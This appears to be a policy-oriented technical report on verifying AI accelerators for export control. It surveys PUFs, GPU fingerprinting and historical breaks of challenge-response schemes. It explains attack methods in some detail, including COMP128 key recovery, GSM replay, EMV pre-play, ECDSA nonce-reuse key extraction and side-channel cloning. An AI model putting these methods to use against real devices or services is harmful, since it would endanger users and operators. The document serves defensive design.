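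These results are encouraging but do not establish that the PUF is secure. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (2026) points out that successful attacks are usually tailored to the structure of a particular PUF, and that a failed attack provides no formal guarantee. For example, attackers of arbiter PUFs first convert the challenge into the Φ values above. Standard models trained only on the raw challenge bits could fail against a new design even if a similar conversion would let an attack succeed.

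A 32-bit challenge is also short enough that a chip's owner could record every answer instead of modelling the PUF. There are about 4.3 billion possible challenges, and a complete table of 32-bit answers would occupy 17 gigabytes. If the PUF answered a million challenges a second, recording them all would take 72 minutes. At a thousand a second it would take 50 days, which is still feasible for somebody who owns the chip.

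*Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) argues that an attack's published accuracy is misleading without the number of challenge-response pairs it used, since an attacker may need far fewer pairs to model one PUF than another. It adds that neural networks have modelled several supposedly harder arbiter designs with fewer pairs than earlier attacks required. Buyers should therefore expect any PUF's resistance to decline as attacks improve, which is a problem for a chip that may have to answer inspectors' challenges for many years.

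### Fingerprinting a GPU

Existing accelerators show manufacturing differences even without a special PUF circuit. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) measured small variations in speed among the processing units of ordinary GPUs using only code on a web page. In an experiment with more than 2,500 devices, adding these measurements to an existing tracking method let websites track a typical device for up to 67% longer. Repeated measurements of the same GPU differed because of noise and other running programs. Advertisers can tolerate this variation, but an inspector would need much greater certainty.

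Tee and Happel adapted the idea to export control in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026). They worried that an owner with laboratory equipment could extract a GPU's device key, and noted that Nvidia did not design confidential computing to withstand advanced physical attacks. In their proposal, the manufacturer records fingerprints of each GPU before the sale, and the GPU must later reproduce one of them when a server requests it.

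The fingerprint comes from a race between threads, which are sequences of instructions that a GPU runs in parallel. A GPU's cores are grouped into blocks called streaming multiprocessors. In each round, one thread from each block tries to read a shared counter and increase it by one. The number a thread reads shows its place in the queue, and the order varies from one GPU to another. The program repeats the race over many rounds and joins the results from all the blocks into a long list of numbers, which is the fingerprint. Hohentanner and colleagues had used a similar race, and Tee and Happel added a warm-up phase, multiple rounds and periodic synchronisation to make the differences between GPUs easier to distinguish from noise.

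The scheme also adds a seed, a number that serves as the challenge, so that an owner cannot replay a single recorded fingerprint. The seed determines which thread in each block takes part in a round and how long that thread waits before racing.

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs through a cloud marketplace. They ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as the registered fingerprints and held back two for verification. They averaged the results over the possible ways of dividing the ten runs. To compare two fingerprints, they added up the differences between corresponding numbers.

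| Verification method | Correct GPU identified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

In a separate test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

The experiment shows that a short program can distinguish unmodified GPUs without any machine learning, but it leaves open most of what an export-control agency would need to know. The registration and verification runs came from the same set of ten, so the results do not show whether a GPU still matches its fingerprint after a year of heavy use. Tee and Happel say that the effects of ageing, temperature, transport and switching the power off and on still need testing. They developed the program by trial and error because Nvidia does not publish the details of its hardware, and they cannot fully explain why it works.

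They also did not test whether an owner could simulate the fingerprint. An owner could collect almost 30,000 fingerprints a day from one GPU and use them to train a model. The history of arbiter PUFs is a reason for caution, although a race among many threads may well be harder to model than a chain of delays. Tee and Happel suggest developing several fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that an owner who had learned to simulate the known ones could not be sure of passing the next check.

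### Twenty-four GPUs and a million candidates

The 100% result measures how reliably the method told the 24 registered GPUs apart, not whether it would reject any other device. For each verification fingerprint, Tee and Happel found the closest registered fingerprint and counted a success if it came from the same GPU. This procedure always returns a best match, so it would assign a 25th GPU, or a simulator, to one of the original 24.

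An inspector has to decide whether a device presented as GPU number 7 is that GPU. This requires a threshold for how similar two fingerprints must be, and Tee and Happel did not set one. The inspector would also need to know the false-acceptance rate, which is the probability that the wrong device's fingerprint meets the threshold.

A sample of 24 GPUs, which form 276 different pairs, is too small to measure a low false-acceptance rate. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of pairs similar enough to be confused would be about 0.03, so the experiment would almost certainly have found none. But an adversary who could search a million candidates would expect to find 100 matches. Even if some threshold separated all 276 pairs, and one treated them as independent trials, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1.1%, which still allows for about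 11,000 matches in a million candidates.

The manufacturer's records are secret, so the adversary would have to base the search on fingerprints measured from the genuine GPU with other seeds. The adversary would also gain little by leaving one real H200 behind to answer for another, unless it could answer for several. Searching through a million settings of a simulator might be more practical. Success would depend on whether a candidate that matches on some seeds also matches on new ones, which the experiment did not examine.

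Tee and Happel found that fingerprints from the same GPU occasionally varied a lot, so a strict threshold would also reject some genuine chips. The confidence interval for the error rate with two runs starts at 1.5%. If genuine chips failed at that rate, daily checks on 100,000 GPUs would produce 1,500 false alarms a day. A looser threshold would reduce these but make it easier for an impostor to pass. Accepting the better of two runs has the same drawback, because an impostor also gets two chances.

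### The cost of enrolment

The manufacturer has to measure every answer before it sells the chip. One fresh seed a day for five years requires 5 × 365 = 1,825 seeds. With one run per seed, the measurement takes

1,825 × 2.9 seconds = 5,293 seconds, or about 1.5 hours per chip

Tee and Happel's accuracy figures depend on eight registration runs per seed, which raises the total to about 12 hours per GPU, or almost 1.2 million GPU-hours for 100,000 GPUs. The delay might be tolerable because a factory could measure many GPUs at once. Weekly checks would reduce the time to less than two hours per GPU.

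These figures are probably too low for a real system. Tee and Happel expect that distinguishing more GPUs will require more runs at both registration and verification. They also suggest recording fingerprints under a range of environmental conditions if the results prove unstable. Measuring at three temperatures would take about 35 hours per chip.

A manufacturer also cannot enrol chips it has already sold. This is a drawback for the H200, which Fleet Intelligence does not attest. If an inspector measured fingerprints in the owner's data centre instead, the records would describe whichever GPUs the owner presented, so the inspector would first have to establish by some other means that they were the right ones.

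The slow measurement has one advantage, since it also slows down an owner who wants to record every answer. If the seed were a 32-bit number, recording one fingerprint for every seed would take a single GPU almost 400 years. (The run time also makes it harder to infer the GPU's distance from the delay.)

### Reuse, exhaustion and theft

GSM's rules show how an operator might be tempted to reuse pairs when they run short. Under 3GPP's standard, a visited network must delete a triplet or mark it as used after one authentication. If it runs out and cannot get more because of a system failure, it may reuse old triplets as many times as the operator allows, unless the home network reports that the subscriber is unknown or barred. Khan and Mitchell call reuse "highly insecure", but a phone company may prefer some risk of fraud to cutting off its customers.

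A compute regulator should not make the same exception. A chip's owner controls its network connection and could cause the failure that leads the verifier to reuse a seed. By then the owner could have recorded the chip's answer to that seed and shipped the chip elsewhere. If the verifier runs out of seeds, it should treat the chip as unverified.

Interruptions can also use up the supply. The verifier cannot safely reuse a seed once it has been sent, even if no answer arrives. If half of all replies went missing and the verifier tried again with a new seed each time, a five-year supply would last two and a half years.

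Gassend and colleagues foresaw a version of this problem for smart cards. An attacker who keeps submitting guesses will exhaust the stored pairs long before guessing correctly, leaving none for the genuine card. They proposed requiring an ordinary digital challenge-response exchange before using up a pair. That works, but it requires a stored key, which the PUF was supposed to replace.

The supply is also difficult to renew. If the verifier collected new fingerprints over the internet, an owner who had already replaced the GPU could register the replacement. Sending inspectors would avoid this, but each chip would need hours of supervised measurement. Gassend and colleagues believed that controlled PUFs could safely renew their pairs over an untrusted network, but the GPU fingerprinting program has no such protection.

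Theft of the table is the most serious risk. As with a stolen database of shared keys, the thief can impersonate any GPU in the table without having it, at least until the recorded challenges run out.

Websites store only one-way digests of passwords to reduce the damage if the stored data is stolen. This does not work directly for GPU fingerprints, because two runs on the same GPU produce slightly different fingerprints, whose digests would have nothing in common. Error correction could solve this if the noise were small enough, but Tee and Happel compare the raw fingerprints, so their verifier has to store them in usable form. The verifier could encrypt the table, but then its security would depend on a secret key.

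The need for secrecy also limits who can check the chips. If the United States gave another government a copy of its table of answers, either government could leak it, and each would have to know which seeds the other had used. Separate tables would remove the need to track each other's seeds, but the manufacturer would have to measure each chip again for every additional verifier.

Fingerprints may be more useful alongside a device key. If the verifier required both a valid signature and a matching fingerprint, someone who stole the table would still need the GPU's key, and an owner who extracted the key would still have to reproduce the fingerprint.

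## Which cryptographic weaknesses have broken challenge-response schemes?

Signing with a device key avoids most of the drawbacks of recorded answers, but only if the cryptography is sound. Attackers have defeated phones, bank cards, a games console and identity cards without opening a chip. They exploited weaknesses in the function that computed the answer, the checks on the challenge, or the way the device generated random numbers and keys.

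### A weak function: COMP128

Many GSM operators computed their SIMs' answers with COMP128, an example function that the industry supplied. COMP128 computes both the answer and the session key from the challenge and the SIM's secret key, Ki. The industry kept the function's design secret. Brumley (2004), in *A3/A8 & COMP128*, recounts that a document containing most of the design leaked in 1997 and that researchers reconstructed the missing four to six lines of code. In April 1998, the Smartcard Developer Association and two Berkeley researchers, David Wagner and Ian Goldberg, announced an attack that recovered Ki from a SIM's answers.

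COMP128 mixes 32 bytes, 16 from Ki and 16 from the challenge, in 40 rounds, but it mixes them too slowly. In a well-designed function, every part of the input soon affects every part of the result. After two rounds of COMP128, the 32 values still form eight separate groups of four, and each group depends on only two bytes of Ki and two bytes of the challenge. The second round also shortens each value from eight bits to seven, so everything those four input bytes contribute must pass through a "narrow pipe" of 4 × 7 = 28 bits.

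Suppose an attacker sends challenges that differ only in the two bytes entering one pipe. If two of them produce the same 28 bits, the rest of the computation is identical and the SIM returns the same answer to both. Cryptographers call this a collision. Among n challenges there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair collides with a probability of about 1 in 2^28, so collisions become likely once n approaches

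√(2^28) = 2^14 = 16,384

This is the birthday paradox, the reason a group of only 23 people is more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. The two challenge bytes allow 65,536 challenges, which is usually more than enough.

Whether two challenges collide depends on the two key bytes that share the pipe, so a collision reveals part of the key. The attacker can test all 65,536 possible values of the pair on a computer and keep the one that makes the two challenges collide. Doing this for all eight pipes recovers the whole of Ki in at most 8 × 65,536 trials, about half a million, whereas trying every 128-bit key would take 2^128.

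The published estimates of the number of challenges are close to the theory. Goldberg (1998) gave the figures for the attack in *Re: TIME Magazine on GSM cell phone crack*, a post to a cryptography mailing list. *COMP128*, a German student paper by Dingfelder, replaced the 2^14 rule of thumb with the average number of challenges needed for a first collision, 20,538, which is about 25% higher.

| Estimate | Challenges for all eight pipes | Answers per second | Time |
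|---|---|---|---|
| Brumley, using 2^14 per pipe | 131,072 | 6 | about 6 hours |
| Dingfelder, using the average wait | 164,303 | about 6.5 | just over 7 hours |
| Goldberg, for the actual attack | 175,000 | 6.25 | just under 8 hours |

Almost all of this time went on waiting for the SIM. The final search took about five seconds on a PC.

If each pipe behaved like a random function, 65,536 challenges would produce about eight collisions on average, and the attack would work on more than 99% of keys. Goldberg reported a slightly lower share, with over 90% of keys weak. He thought, but was not certain, that the strongest keys would require about 1.4 million challenges, which would take two and a half days at the same speed.

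The SIM revealed only 32 of COMP128's 128 output bits, but this did not prevent the attack, which, as Goldberg explained, depends only on whether two answers match. Two unrelated outputs agree in those 32 bits about once in 4.3 billion pairs. Because 20,538 challenges form 211 million pairs, Dingfelder put the chance of a false match at about 5% per pipe. After a false match, the attacker looked for another match.

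With Ki, an attacker could make a second SIM, charge calls to the subscriber and decrypt the subscriber's calls. The original attack required the card and its PIN (Handschuh and Paillier, *Reducing the Collision Probability of Alleged Comp128*, 2000). According to *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication* (Barkan, Biham and Keller, first appeared in 2003), a fake base station could also collect the answers over the air within a few hours.

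Card makers responded by limiting how many challenges a SIM would answer in its lifetime. Dingfelder mentions a limit of 50,000 and Brumley mentions one of about 65,000, both too few challenges for the 1998 attack. By 2004, attackers had learned to also exploit the later rounds and needed only about 20,000 challenges, which took less than an hour.

An accelerator would be more exposed to an attack like this than a SIM because it can answer faster. At 1,000 answers a second, an attacker could collect 175,000 in under three minutes. A lifetime limit of 50,000 answers would allow hourly checks for five years (43,800 answers), but an owner could deliberately use it up and then claim that the chip could no longer be tested. A function that cryptographers have studied in public for years is better protection, especially in hardware, where the manufacturer cannot replace the function after the sale.

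### Replayed challenges: GSM and its successors

A GSM phone cannot check who sent a challenge or whether it is new. This matters because the SIM computes the session key only from the challenge and its secret key, Ki, so a repeated challenge produces the same session key.

Barkan and colleagues combined these gaps with an attack on A5/2, a cipher for GSM calls that was deliberately weakened for export. They could recover an A5/2 session key in less than a second from a few dozen milliseconds of encrypted conversation. Most networks in Europe used the stronger A5/1, but the vast majority of phones also supported A5/2, and both ciphers used the same session key.

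An eavesdropper could therefore record a call encrypted with the stronger cipher, together with its challenge, which the network sends unencrypted. If a fake base station later sent the phone the same challenge and told it to use A5/2, the phone would encrypt its reply with the old session key. The eavesdropper could recover the key from that reply and decrypt the recording. Barkan and colleagues noted that the fake base station attack could happen years after the call, or when the victim was in another country.

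Wagner (2003), in *Re: Code breakers crack GSM cellphone encryption*, disputed a claim that the result was old news. He said the underlying flaw was that the session key did not depend on which cipher was used. The design lacked what cryptographers call key separation, in which each use of a secret has its own key so that a break in one use does not expose the others. Barkan and colleagues recommended unrelated keys for the new A5/3 cipher, or a move to third-generation (3G) networks.

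They also described a way to make calls at a victim's expense by passing the network's challenge to the victim's phone and relaying the phone's answer back. GSM gives a phone 12 seconds to answer, so the relay's extra delay of less than a second would not stand out.

#### How 3G phones check the challenge

3G introduced a protocol called Authentication and Key Agreement (AKA), and later generations use versions of it. The SIM and the home network still share a secret key K, but each also keeps a sequence number. The home network sends two values with its random challenge: the sequence number, which it masks so that eavesdroppers cannot use it to follow a subscriber, and

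network code = MAC(K, sequence number, challenge)

(The MAC also covers a short field of settings.) The SIM removes the mask and then makes two checks before it answers.

1. It recomputes the network code with its own copy of K. If the codes differ, the challenge did not come from the home network.
2. It compares the sequence number with those it has already accepted. If the number is too old, somebody may be replaying the challenge.

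The SIM also derives a key that protects the network's later instructions, including the choice of cipher, from tampering. These changes stop the replay that worked against GSM. However, the sequence number adds a new problem, because the SIM and the home network can get out of sync. When a SIM rejects a number as too old, it returns its own latest number, also masked, so the home network can resynchronize.

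Researchers have since examined AKA with formal analysis, which means describing the protocol and the attacker's abilities mathematically and using software to search for message sequences that violate a stated goal. In *New Privacy Issues in Mobile Telephony*, Arapinis, Mancini and colleagues (2012) found that the two checks produced different error messages. An attacker who had recorded a challenge meant for a particular phone could replay it to all the phones in an area. The intended phone would return a sequence number error, while every other phone would return a network code error, so the attacker could tell whether the subscriber was nearby.

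The masked number also leaked information. Borgaonkar, Hirschi and colleagues (2019), in *New Privacy Threat on 3G, 4G, and Upcoming 5G AKA Protocols*, observed that the mask in the SIM's reply depends only on K and the challenge. If an attacker replays one challenge at two different times, the SIM uses the same mask twice. The mask is combined with the number by exclusive-or (⊕), an operation in which equal values cancel:

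(number₁ ⊕ mask) ⊕ (number₂ ⊕ mask) = number₁ ⊕ number₂

From several such replies, the attacker can estimate how far the sequence number has advanced and therefore how much the subscriber has used the phone.

Cremers and Dehnel-Wild (2019), in *Component-Based Formal Analysis of 5G-AKA*, found a more serious problem. If two phones authenticated at almost the same time, parts of the network could confuse the two sessions and attach one subscriber's identity to another's keys. Whether this could happen depended on assumptions about the network's internal connections that the standard did not state, so an operator could follow the standard and still build a vulnerable network. The researchers worked with 3GPP on a correction.

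None of these findings reveals K, and tracking a GPU is less intrusive than tracking a person. Only the confusion between sessions is also a concern for GPU checks. If an inspectorate checks thousands of GPUs at once, a software error could credit one GPU's answer to another. The verifier should therefore use a different nonce for each GPU and check the device identity inside the signed message, rather than rely on the connection that delivered the answer.

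#### When the network does not ask

Even a sound protocol gives no protection if the verifier skips it. The Black Hat presentation *Ghost SIM attack* describes copying a SIM's identity and other readable data, but not its secret key, to a second card. The copy fails if the network sends a challenge, but operators do not challenge a phone every time it connects, partly to limit network traffic. All seven operators tested in Europe and Asia accepted the copy on 4G. The attack requires access to an unlocked phone or to a SIM without a PIN. The presentation recommends that operators always authenticate a phone when it first connects.

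A compute regulator would also be tempted to save effort by treating a GPU as verified because it passed a challenge last week. If an owner can disconnect a GPU, substitute another machine and reconnect without a new challenge, the device key does not protect against the substitution. The verifier should require a response to a new challenge whenever a GPU enrols, reconnects or moves.

Replaying a challenge to an accelerator is mostly harmless if the device key only signs attestations, since the owner only gets another signature on an old nonce. It becomes dangerous if the same key, or the same challenge, also produces session keys for customers' data. Manufacturers can avoid this by using a separate key for each purpose.

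### Predictable challenges: pre-play attacks on bank cards

Some cash machines and shop terminals have sent challenges that a criminal could predict. Under EMV, the international standard for chip cards, the terminal sends the card a 32-bit "unpredictable number". The card returns a MAC over that number, the amount, the date and other details, using a key it shares with the issuing bank.

Bond, Choudary and colleagues (2014), in *Chip and Skim*, investigated cash withdrawals made in Majorca in 2011 that an HSBC customer from Malta disputed. In the machine's logs, the first 17 bits of the supposedly unpredictable numbers stayed the same, and the other 15 looked like a counter that restarted about every three minutes. The researchers also found weak random number generators in other machines in service. The logs do not establish that anyone used this weakness to take the customer's money.

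In a pre-play attack, a criminal who briefly controls a terminal collects a card's answers to numbers that a cash machine will use later. A counterfeit card can then return the right answer when the machine uses one of those numbers. If the numbers come from a 15-bit counter, there are only 32,768 possible values, and someone who knows roughly when the machine will reach a given value can do much better than guess. The criminal must also predict the amount and the date, because the MAC covers them. The withdrawal looks to the bank as if the genuine card had made it, so it is hard for the customer to get a refund.

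The certification test had encouraged the error. According to Bond and colleagues, it checked that a terminal produced different numbers in four consecutive transactions. A counter always passes this test, while even a good random generator has a tiny chance of failing it. A few numbers are not enough to establish unpredictability, so testers have to examine how the machine generates them.

The researchers also found a flaw that would remain even with perfect generators. The terminal chooses the number and the bank checks the answer, but the bank has no independent evidence of when the terminal chose the number. Malicious software in the terminal could replace the number sent to the bank with one the criminal already had an answer for. The bank would see that the number and answer matched and approve the payment.

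An export inspector who lets the owner's server generate the nonce is in the same position as the bank. A 15-bit counter would be useless as a nonce even if the inspector generated it, because a GPU signing 100 answers a second could sign one for every possible value in about five and a half minutes.

If two governments need to trust the same check, each could contribute a random value and the GPU could sign both. Each government would then know the answer was fresh, even if the other had colluded with the owner.

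### Repeated randomness: how a signature can reveal its key

ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme based on elliptic curves, requires the signer to choose a new secret random number k for every signature. This k is separate from the nonce in the challenge, which anyone may see. If a signer uses the same k for two different messages, anyone with both signatures can calculate the private key.

An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The signer computes r from k, using the curve, in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse. The other number satisfies

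s × k = m + r × d (mod n)

where m is a digest of the message, d is the private key and n is a large public number. "Mod n" means that only the remainder after division by n counts. One signature gives one equation with two unknowns, k and d, so it does not reveal either of them.

A toy example with n = 23 shows what goes wrong when k repeats. Suppose a device signs the digests 4 and 10, and both signatures have r = 3. The identical r is visible to everyone and reveals that k was the same. The values of s are 5 and 20, so

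5k = 4 + 3d (mod 23)

20k = 10 + 3d (mod 23)

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes d:

15k = 6 (mod 23)

The solution is k = 5, because 15 × 5 = 75, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 23. Putting k = 5 into the first equation gives 25 = 4 + 3d, so 3d = 21 and the private key is d = 7. These values also satisfy the second equation, since 20 × 5 = 100 and 10 + 21 = 31 both leave a remainder of 8 when divided by 23. Real systems use numbers of about 256 bits, but the calculation is the same and takes a computer a fraction of a second.

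The PlayStation 3 ran only software that carried a valid Sony signature. In December 2010, a group called fail0verflow announced at a hackers' conference in Berlin that Sony had used the same secret number, k, for every signature, although each signature needs a new one. The group could calculate private keys from signatures that Sony had distributed, then sign programs that the consoles would accept as Sony's own.

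An attacker can recover a private key even if the k values never repeat. In 2024 Fabian Bäumer and Marcus Brinkmann of Ruhr University Bochum found that PuTTY, a program for logging in to remote computers, generated k for one type of key as a 521-bit number whose first 9 bits were always zero. Each signature revealed a little information about the private key, and about 60 were enough to recover it.

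In compute governance, the licence-signing key is in the same position as Sony's, because an authority would use it to sign many licences and send them to the owners who might want to forge one. Suppose a faulty generator produced k values with only 32 bits of entropy. If the authority issued one licence to each of 100,000 chips, there would be a 69% chance, by the birthday calculation, that two licences shared a k. An owner who obtained both could issue licences for every chip that trusts the key. With a sound 256-bit generator, the chance of a repeat is negligible.

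Device keys face the same danger on a smaller scale, because an owner can request signatures until the chip makes an error. Signers can avoid relying on a random generator by computing k from the private key and the message. Different messages then get different values of k, and repeating a message is safe because it produces the same signature again. The chip still needs physical protection against an owner who disturbs it during the computation.

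### Weak keys from certified hardware: ROCA

A flaw in key generation can expose a private key before the device has signed anything. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) reported such a flaw, usually known as ROCA, in a software library from Infineon, a German chipmaker whose security chips were in identity cards, passports and computers. The chips generated keys for RSA, another common signature scheme. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and the scheme is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from the product.

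Infineon's library did not choose its primes freely. To find them quickly, it used only primes of the form

p = j × M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is the product of many small primes and is the same for every key of a given size. Only j and a vary. For the smallest keys that the researchers studied, a prime of 256 bits had only about 99 bits of entropy. The researchers adapted a known mathematical method to exploit this structure. They needed only the public key, and the chip's random generator could be working perfectly.

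The researchers estimated that a single processor core could find a 1,024-bit RSA private key in at most three months and a 2,048-bit one in at most 100 years. The work divides easily among machines, so 1,000 cores could find the 2,048-bit key in about five weeks. The library had been in use since at least 2012, and the researchers estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected. Many of these devices had passed demanding security certifications.

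Estonia had to suspend the certificates on some 760,000 identity cards. Cardholders could keep their cards because the chips also supported elliptic-curve keys, which the government could switch to with a software update. A card that supported only the faulty method would have needed replacing.

Accelerators that generate their own device keys could have a flaw like Infineon's. Generating keys on the chip spares the factory from holding a copy, but nobody outside the chip sees how the keys are made. If the method were flawed in this way, a thief could calculate private keys from a list of the GPUs' public keys and use other hardware to answer challenges in those GPUs' place.

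Manufacturers can reduce the risk by publishing their key-generation method and letting outsiders test a large sample of public keys before the chips ship. Researchers can recognise a key from Infineon's library almost instantly, but such a test detects only known flaws. Chips could also include a second signature scheme, as the Estonian cards did, to allow recovery from an unknown flaw.

The amount of computation needed would protect most individual GPUs. At 100 core-years each, finding the keys of 100,000 GPUs could take up to 10 million core-years. But a licence-signing key of the same size and with the same flaw would take no more computation to break than a single GPU's key. An attacker could do it in five weeks on 1,000 cores, a small effort for the ability to license every chip that trusts the key.

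## Can the key be taken out of the chip or stolen from whoever keeps a copy?

Sound cryptography stops people who see only a device's answers from working out its key. It doesn't protect against someone who takes measurements from the chip while it computes, or who breaks into a company that kept a copy of the key. Researchers have cloned modern SIM cards using such measurements, and intruders stole the SIM keys of South Korea's largest phone operator.

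### Measuring or disturbing a chip

A chip's power consumption depends slightly on the values it is processing. In a side-channel attack, someone measures the chip's power consumption, electromagnetic emissions or timing, and uses the measurements to work out the key. The attacker doesn't have to open the chip or find a flaw in the cryptographic algorithm.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Small Tweaks Do Not Help*, attacked 3G and 4G SIM cards from several operators and manufacturers by measuring the cards' power use. The cards ran MILENAGE, a set of functions built on AES, the standard encryption algorithm, which has no known practical weakness. Within a few minutes, the researchers recovered everything needed to clone the cards.

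AES begins by combining each byte of the key with one byte of the input. An attacker can therefore guess a single byte of the key, predict how the chip's power use would vary over many challenges if the guess were right, and compare the prediction with the recorded power use. A 128-bit key has 16 bytes with 256 possible values each, so the attacker has only 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses to test, compared with 2^128 for the whole key at once.

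MILENAGE also mixes a second secret, chosen by the operator, into the challenge before AES processes it. The first set of guesses then reveals only a combination of the two secrets. But the attacker can separate them by repeating the analysis on the next round of AES, so the second secret only doubles the number of guesses to 8,192.

Designers can hide the key behind random values that change with every computation. This makes the chip larger and slower, and usually only increases the number of recordings an attacker needs. An accelerator's owner could make as many recordings as the chip allows.

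In a fault attack, the attacker disturbs the chip, for example with a brief drop in voltage or a laser pulse, so that it makes a mistake. This can defeat signers that avoid repeated random numbers by computing k from the private key and the message. If such a chip signs the same message twice and a fault changes r the second time, the two signatures share a k:

s₁ × k = m + r₁ × d (mod n)

s₂ × k = m + r₂ × d (mod n)

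Only k and d are unknown, and two equations are enough to find them. In the earlier toy example (n = 23, m = 4, k = 5, d = 7), a correct signature has r₁ = 3 and s₁ = 5. If a fault changed r to 8, the chip would output s₂ = 12, and anyone with both signatures could calculate d. A chip can prevent this by checking each signature before releasing it, or by mixing a fresh random value into k. Both take a little computing time.

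Invasive attacks open the chip and read its wiring or memory. Petrie and Aarne (2025) expect that tampering with a chip's internal logic would take advanced tools such as a focused ion beam machine (*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). That probably rules out most smugglers, but not a government or a chip company.

### Intel's attestation keys for under $1,000

Attacks on server processors are much cheaper than experts had assumed. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) reported the extraction of attestation keys from fully updated Intel servers. The researchers fitted an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its socket and recorded the traffic. They built the set-up for less than $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

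Intel's servers encrypt the data they write to protected memory, but the encryption is deterministic. The same value written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an observer who can't read a value can still tell when the server writes it there again.

The researchers used this to watch the processor sign. To compute r from k, the signing software fills a table with precomputed values and then looks up one entry for each successive piece of k. By matching the ciphertexts it read with those in the table, they learned k. In the signature equation, d is then the only unknown:

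d = (s × k − m) / r (mod n)

In the toy example, knowing that k = 5 gives 3d = 25 − 4 = 21, so d = 7. One signature was enough to recover the key, even though the random generator worked correctly.

The key they obtained certifies the other keys that an Intel server uses for attestation. Its holder can sign a report claiming that any software is running under Intel's protection, on a machine that has no protection at all. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses such hardware, puts the time for the attack at about 15 minutes. According to the essay, the researchers forged a report with nonsensical measurements and it still passed at Intel's highest trust level. (They also passed off another computer's GPU attestation as their own, which is a relay.)

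Intel chose deterministic encryption when it moved the technology from personal computers to servers, to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so those processors will keep the weakness.

KU Leuven reports that its researchers and colleagues at the University of Birmingham also extracted sensitive data from protected servers, using a module that cost less than 50 euros. Their attack, Battering RAM, makes two memory addresses refer to the same place. Intel says that an integrity-checking mode on its newer processors adds protection against this. Intel makes no such claim for attacks that only observe memory traffic.

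### What the manufacturers promise

Intel and AMD both consider such physical attacks out of scope and do not treat these results as failures of their products. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position and lists three affected generations of Xeon processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues had extracted signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, but they did not report taking AMD's own attestation key.

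The exclusion is reasonable for a hospital renting servers in a guarded data centre, which is mainly worried about a hacker or a dishonest administrator working remotely. It is a poor fit for export control, where the chip's owner may be the one physically tampering with it.

Nvidia promises slightly more than Intel and AMD. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, a company white paper (Nertney, 2023), lists protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, including interposers on memory and on PCIe, the connection between the GPU and the rest of the server. It puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. But Nvidia relies on the processor manufacturer's encryption for data in the server's own memory, and Intel and AMD had already excluded the interposer attacks on that memory that Nvidia hoped to protect against.

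### Has anyone extracted an Nvidia device key?

TEE.fail yielded processor keys. Nobody appears to have published an extraction of the device key from an Nvidia data-centre GPU.

The same attack would be hard to repeat on the GPU. According to Nertney, Nvidia burns a private identity key into fuses in each H100. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, conclude that only a dedicated security processor inside the chip can read it. They inferred this from patents and the behaviour of Nvidia's software, because much of the design is secret. The GPU's main memory is also in the same package as the processor, which leaves no socket for an interposer.

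The GPU signs attestation reports with a separate attestation key, not with its identity key. It derives the attestation key at each full reset from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and the identity key certifies it. Someone who extracted an attestation key could sign reports only as that GPU with that firmware, and a verifier could make the stolen key useless by refusing old firmware versions. The identity key most needs protecting for governance, because someone who extracted it could certify new attestation keys at will.

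Attackers have taken other keys from Nvidia hardware. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack that lets one program on a desktop or workstation GPU read another's data. It uses Rowhammer, which corrupts memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. The attack recovered the victim program's private encryption key in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although each key was in memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds. These were temporary application keys in ordinary GPU memory, so the result does not show that the fused key can be extracted.

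The lack of a published key extraction is only weak evidence that the key is safe, because researchers have had few reasons to try and a smuggling ring that succeeded would not announce it. Gu and colleagues exclude attacks that involve opening the package. They say the GPU's dense, layered construction makes such attacks technically hard and likely to damage the chip permanently.

The risk of damaging a GPU while extracting its key deters smugglers, because they would want the GPU to train models abroad while they used a copy of its key to answer the inspector's challenges. If extraction ruined the GPU, the copied key would not hide any diverted computing. But if the verifier accepts a valid key from any genuine GPU without checking which one it belongs to, smugglers could ruin one GPU and use its key to pass checks for any number of other machines.

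### When somebody else keeps a copy

A SIM's secret key is stored in at least two places, the card and the home operator's database. The card's manufacturer normally generates the key, writes it into the card and sends a copy to the operator.

In February 2015, Scahill and Begley's *The Great SIM Heist* in The Intercept used documents from Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, to report that British and American intelligence agencies had targeted these deliveries. The agencies had allegedly broken into the network of Gemalto, which made about two billion SIM cards a year, and collected keys in bulk. With a SIM's key and a recording of an encrypted call, an eavesdropper can work out the session key without contacting the network, so the theft leaves no sign in the operator's records.

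Six days after the report, Gemalto said that the operation had probably happened, but that the intruders had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. It also said that by 2010 it was already using a secure system for most deliveries. Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts, since the leaked documents were the agencies' descriptions of their own success and Gemalto was investigating itself in a hurry. The number of keys taken from the company is still unknown.

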